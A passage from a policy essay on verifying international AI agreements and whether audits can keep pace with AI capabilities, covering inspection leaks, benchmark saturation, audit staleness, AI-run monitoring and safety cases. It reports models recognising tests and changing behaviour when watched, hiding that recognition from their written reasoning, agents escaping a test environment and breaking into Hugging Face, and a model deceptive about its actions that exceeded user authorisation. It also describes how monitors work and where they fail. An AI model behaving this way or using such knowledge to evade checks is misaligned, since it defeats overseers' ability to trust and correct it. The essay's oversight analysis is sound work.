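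So far the two countries have a September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, with no verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recommends judging the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes dangerous misunderstandings less likely. Daley's scheme would require more, but much less than a limit on capabilities. Each side could train what it liked as long as it declared large runs and let the secretariat check them. Even this might not appeal to a country that expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead in secret.

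### Inspectors as spies

A foreign inspector who checks a training run may learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and where the supply of chips is weakest. Daley warns that better analysis increases this risk. Someone who combined a series of harmless-looking reports about chip use with satellite images and hiring data could work out a company's research schedule. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with more capable AI.

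He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. A more powerful monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley proposes designing each check so that the inspected state can see exactly what information leaves the building. In the hypothetical inspection, the trusted cluster reports only whether it found a problem. The parties could hire experts to attack the system beforehand and measure how much more repeated reports would reveal. Such tests would reduce leaks but not eliminate them, and they wouldn't cover what intelligence agencies learned by other means. Each government would have to decide whether the warning it gained about its rival was worth the information it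 gave away.

### Who controls the inspectorate

A body that could license or stop frontier AI would have enormous power, and Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing for this reason. His *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that AI's risks are too varied for one licensing body to handle, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on that body. He would leave much of the work of verifying safety claims to private organisations.

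Private verifiers would spread the power more widely, but many of them would depend on the companies for income or access. Limiting licences to a few catastrophic risks would address some of Ball's concern about scope, but a government could still use a licence to favour a friendly company.

The most centralised option is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would develop advanced AI for everyone. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a system of inspections, but might erode national sovereignty. If the people in charge abused the technology, nobody outside the organisation would have comparable AI.

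Weak international oversight also risks concentrating power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI for security reasons in any case, and fears that intelligence agencies or political appointees will end up with that control. He wants security measures that distribute some of the power. An inspectorate could be one such measure if it had the right to examine AI but not to run it. It wouldn't need to own copies of the weights or be able to turn off another country's chips. Separate organisations could keep the chip register, run the tests and judge disputed findings, so that capturing one wouldn't let anyone secretly corrupt the other two.

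### Starting without the two powers, or after a crisis

Other countries could begin oversight without waiting for the United States and China. According to PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join with EU members and make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. This would work best on companies that want customers in those markets, and would have little effect on a secret government project.

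Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt an AI safety "pact" at its Manchester summit in November 2027. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report, he would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments would then want a working inspection system within weeks, which is too little time to invent one. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend developing verification technology now so that countries that distrust each other can reach agreements later. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing and trying out monitoring methods that states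 later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley proposes starting the same way with AI, through joint or parallel exercises in which companies and independent scientists test what a monitoring system can detect and what secrets it leaks. Neither government would have to accept a limit on AI before taking part.

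## Can auditing keep pace with the growth of AI capabilities?

AI models would keep improving while companies and scientists carried out the joint exercises that Daley proposes. Pessimists expect auditors to fall further behind each year, because tests become too easy, models recognise them, audits take months and few people can do the work. Optimists reply that AI can do much of the auditing, that a power meter works regardless of how capable the model is, and that regulators can make developers wait. Both are partly right, because auditors can probably keep pace in checking how much computation a developer used and whether it ran a required test, but they are already struggling to establish how a model would behave outside a test. More time alone won't solve that problem.

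### Tests that run out of hard questions

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs. METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, then fits a curve to the models' results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. To estimate h, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails.

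In 2026 METR began to run out of tasks that models failed. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that month, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR had little evidence for an upper limit because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

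Mathematics tests also became too easy for the best models. When the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version 14 months later, in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate good models from better ones.

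The obvious response is to write harder tests. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This gave its tests some room to measure more capable models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR doesn't regard the problem as solved. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

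Longer tests also cost more. Suppose METR paid three people $150 an hour to attempt each of 50 tasks, and each task took 160 hours. The total would be $3.6 million, which a government could easily afford, but each attempt would take a month of full-time work. The cost and the wait would double every time the horizon doubled. Researchers can estimate a task's length instead of timing people, which is faster but adds another source of error.

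In July METR tried a measure without a fixed ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and an AI model achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or around $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. That leaves plenty of room to measure better models, but the measure covers only one narrow task so far, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

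Inspectors can still use a saturated test to enforce a rule if the rule's threshold lies within the test's range. Suppose an agreement requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a weapons test. If a model scores 99%, the safeguards apply, and inspectors don't need to know what it would have scored on a harder test.

But once a model crosses such a threshold, its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to cause harm. The auditor then has to judge whether the safeguards work and whether the model will behave well, which is much harder than measuring what it can do. Anthropic may have reached this point with AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in November that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

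### Whether the trend exaggerates the problem

Some critics think charts of AI progress make models look more capable than they are. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin pointed out in January that METR's original tasks had answers a computer could score, involved no other people or AI agents, and rarely punished mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its staff's work. In that data, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

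Results from METR's new tasks partly support these critics. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

If the critics are right, auditors have more time than the charts suggest, at least for risks that depend on good judgement in messy situations. This doesn't apply to hacking, because software can check whether an attack worked. Developers can therefore train models on hacking in the same way as on coding and mathematics, where progress has been fastest. Governments worried about cyberattacks should not be much reassured if a model is bad at choosing research projects.

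### Models that recognise a test

A model that notices it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. Researchers from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Leading models were surprisingly good at telling test transcripts from real ones, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

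Transluce's August study of how models treat employees of AI companies concerns a related ability, known in the study as user awareness. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the identity of the user Claude was talking to and kept the task the same. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude saw the user's email address and a short note about their work, as it might in the programming tool Claude Code.

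For each identity, Claude answered about 100 items of each kind. It said what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was of acting that way, estimated its chance of solving hard exam questions, graded other answers, and responded to requests that were close to harmful. The table shows how much its behaviour changed for famous people in AI, compared with ordinary users.

| Measure | Average change |
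|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard question | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade for a quoted answer, out of 10 | 0.11 lower |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in a dilemma | 4 percentage points higher |
| How often it reasoned before answering a borderline request | 10 percentage points higher |
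| Outright refusals | About the same |

Some people had a much larger effect than average. Claude's confidence fell by 5 percentage points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers found no evidence that she or anyone else had sought special treatment. When they tested her identity on 24 models from six families, confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16.

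Newer models rarely revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned her identity 30% of the time, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, even though their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Auditors therefore can't assume that a model hasn't recognised an inspector just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

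The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded answers, so it doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities from inspectors. In an earlier pilot, the researchers found no effect on more objective questions, such as whether a transcript showed a model cheating on its task. The finding is worrying mainly because developers almost certainly didn't intend the behaviour. If training can produce small changes in response to a name, it might produce larger ones in response to signs of a safety test.

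Auditors could use the same design to check their own work by giving a model identical tasks under an inspector's name and an ordinary customer's name, then comparing the results. A difference would be a warning. If the results matched, the model might still have recognised the test from the task itself.

Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that auditors need to observe models when the models don't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that looking at random real conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. OpenAI's experience supports both points. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff who used a new long-running model saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Discovering failures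 only after they happen is acceptable when they are minor, but not when they are catastrophic.

White-box access may help, because Gurnee and colleagues found signs in a model's internal activity that it had recognized a test. But nobody has shown that their tool would detect every case. Steinhardt said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

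An audit describes the models available at the time. If the length of task that the newest models can handle doubles every d months, then t months after the audit, the newest model can handle tasks 2^(t/d) times as long as the audited model could.

| Time since the auditors examined the model | If task length doubles every four months | If it doubles every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times as long | 1.1 times |
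| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |

METR's review of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, long enough for AI capabilities to grow by a factor of roughly one and a half on the faster trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so one or two of them were probably completed during the review. Preparation added to the delay. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said Anthropic and METR had started the process earlier in the year.

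METR could keep up better than these dates suggest because Anthropic gave it data on the unreleased models. Its November report described the situation in October, whereas a review limited to the models on sale in August would have been out of date on publication. Evaluators who stay inside a company can update their conclusions continuously. Brundage and colleagues propose adding a new review after each major release or serious incident.

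The trend may not continue. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and wasn't confident. A sudden jump in capabilities between two models would be worse for auditors than steady growth, because they could not predict when their conclusions would become outdated.

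A model that handles tasks 1.7 times as long isn't necessarily 1.7 times as dangerous. An auditor needs to know how far the model is from a dangerous level, and how soon its successors will get there. If danger begins at tasks of length D and the model's horizon is h, the time left is

months left = d × log₂(D / h)

Suppose d is four months and danger begins at a time horizon of 80 hours. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which would leave about 11 months. If the true horizon were 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, only about five weeks would remain. If it were 5 hours, there would be 16 months. Better measurement could therefore help more than a faster audit. Until measurement improves, a cautious auditor would base the expiry date on the top of the interval.

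### Finding enough auditors

A company can hire thousands of people to build models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand.

Narrow audits need few people. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each released six models a year, and each release needed an assessment of that size, 18 auditors could do them all. But METR was answering a limited set of questions about the speed of research. If a full audit needed 40 different specialists, auditing five companies continuously would take 200 people, and many of them could earn far more by building models.

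Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. They suggest that organisations form consortia, so that none has to employ every kind of expert, and that governments protect good-faith auditors from legal action. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Common standards would save auditors from negotiating every assessment from scratch, though developers would have an interest in keeping the standards easy to meet.

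Training auditors also takes time. If an auditor needs two years to qualify, and the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, that length will have grown 64-fold by the end of the course. Much of what the auditor had learned about testing a particular model would be obsolete. Skills such as interviewing staff, tracing records and checking computer security would last longer, and an inspectorate could start training people in them now.

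### Letting AI do the auditing

AI could relieve the shortage by reading records and running tests. METR used AI for some of this work when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Reviewing models' reasoning will become less effective if they write out less of it.

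OpenAI's monitoring system is the most impressive example so far. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token. When they flag something suspicious, other models review the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and AI investigators examine the whole transcript to decide whether to alert a person.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. During a live incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

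Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. If that ratio holds, a company that runs ten times as many agents can buy ten times as much monitoring, which it could not do with human auditors alone.

But these are OpenAI's own results, and the replay tested the system on an incident that the company had already studied. Neither case shows how many incidents the system misses or how many false alarms it raises. False alarms could overwhelm the people who have to respond. If the system sent 1,000 alerts a day and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

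AI models also have weaknesses as judges. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in November that they can miss harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. In August the company had tested a model on judging proposals for safety research, and it agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agreed with each other, but it is too low to let a model decide which safety evidence to believe. METR's staff also found none of the evaluations that AI models had designed useful, and human auditors still did better than automated ones in the 2025 sandbagging game.

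An audit that relies on the developer's own models is also weaker because those models may share blind spots. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given flaw only 0.8% of the time. If they share the same blind spots, that figure could rise to 20%. An inspectorate would do better to use models from several developers, or its own, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

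For now, AI seems best suited to work that people can check, such as searching millions of log entries for a particular action. People still have to decide what to search for. A more hopeful possibility is that researchers will learn how a monitor's success depends on its own ability and that of the model it watches. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists this as a research goal. The results could show whether inspectors can rely on an older, trusted model to supervise a newer, untrusted one.

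### What stays measurable

Many of an inspector's questions are about buildings, machines and past events, and they don't necessarily get harder to answer as models become more intelligent. Inspecting a data centre with 20,000 chips takes as long when the chips are training an exceptional model as when they are training a mediocre one.

| Question | Main evidence | Does it get harder as models improve? |
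|---|---|---|
| How much compute did this site use? | Chip counts, power records, re-run samples | Not necessarily |
| Did the developer run the agreed test on these weights? | Signed results, dated logs | Not if the model can't alter the records |
| Did the developer follow its own safety rules? | Documents, interviews, release records | Somewhat, as AI agents take over more of the work |
| What can the model do? | Tests, fine-tuning | Yes, because auditors need harder tests |
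| What would the model do in a situation that nobody has tested? | Behaviour, written reasoning, internal activity | Yes, and probably the most |

An answer to one of the easier questions can still become less useful, for example if better algorithms make a compute limit meaningless.

More capable models could threaten the records too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A model with broad access to a company's systems might be able to change that company's logs. OpenAI has recommended that developers keep transcripts of their AI agents in storage that nobody can edit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An inspectorate should ask for the same protection for compute records and test results, and keep copies outside the developer's control.

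The tools for these checks have serious gaps, especially for frontier training and for finding hidden chips. Most of those gaps are engineering problems that money and time can reduce, but nobody knows whether the same is true of the difficulty of predicting what a model will do.

### Making development wait

A regulator could keep AI development from outpacing auditing by requiring developers to wait. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described one such arrangement, in which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability delays release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

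OpenAI proposed something similar on 29 September 2026, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A developer would write a structured safety document before a reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also track how often models recognised tests, and would set limits beyond which they could not proceed.

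OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company accepts that this slows releases. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised.

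After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a central control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop work even when doing so sets it back considerably.

Making developers wait for audits would slow the growth of capabilities. Suppose a developer starts a new round of training every three months, and each round makes the tasks its model can complete 1.7 times as long. If each round had to wait for a three-month audit, the same gain would take six months, and task length would double about every eight months instead of every four. Auditors would also always be examining the newest model. The slowdown would be smaller if the developer used the waiting time to improve its algorithms.

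Under a rule of this kind, if auditors cannot work out what they are looking at, work stops until someone produces enough evidence to continue. Without the rule, the developer can keep training while the auditors try to understand the system. The danger is that everyone involved will want to accept weak evidence as the delay becomes more expensive.

OpenAI's version would need major changes before other countries could rely on it. Its own managers hold the vetoes, and its advisory group and board committee oversee the decisions. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although OpenAI's later process extends to deployment. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

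One company's restraint may also help its rivals. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic had just argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but if each company decides for itself when to wait, the most confident one sets the pace. An international agreement would have to apply the same test to every company and give an outside body the final decision.

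More time doesn't necessarily produce better evidence either. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case covers a system in a given context. If a developer gives the model a new tool or wider access, the context changes and someone has to revise the safety case. Mowshowitz worries that a safety case built from a list of known risks will leave out the unknown ones. He doubts that even all of OpenAI's measures together would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he thinks they would be a great improvement.

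### What each side would have to show

Pessimists have good evidence that tests of ability quickly stop being useful and that models respond to signs of who is using them. To show that auditing as a whole will fail, they would also need to show that growing capabilities defeat checks on chips and records, or that those checks can't prevent a catastrophe without reliable knowledge of how models behave. The second claim looks more plausible, because a developer could declare every chip, keep perfect records and still build a model that nobody can control.

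Optimists need better evidence that automated auditors work. They could give the auditors many models, some with planted flaws and some without, and publish the detection and false-alarm rates. The trial would have to include models more capable than the auditors and models from other developers. Even good results would leave some doubt about flaws that arise by accident, because planted ones may be easier to find. Optimists would also need an example of a developer that stopped a valuable training run because an outside auditor refused to approve it, since OpenAI's pauses were its own decisions.

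The two sides could settle part of their disagreement with forecasts. Before a company's staff started to use a new model, auditors would record with an outside body how often they expected the model to exceed its permissions during the next three months. They would later compare the forecast with the logs. If the forecasts stayed accurate over several generations of models, auditors would have reason to trust their tests. If the errors grew with each generation, a regulator would know that the tests were becoming less useful and could demand stronger evidence, or a longer wait, before the next model.
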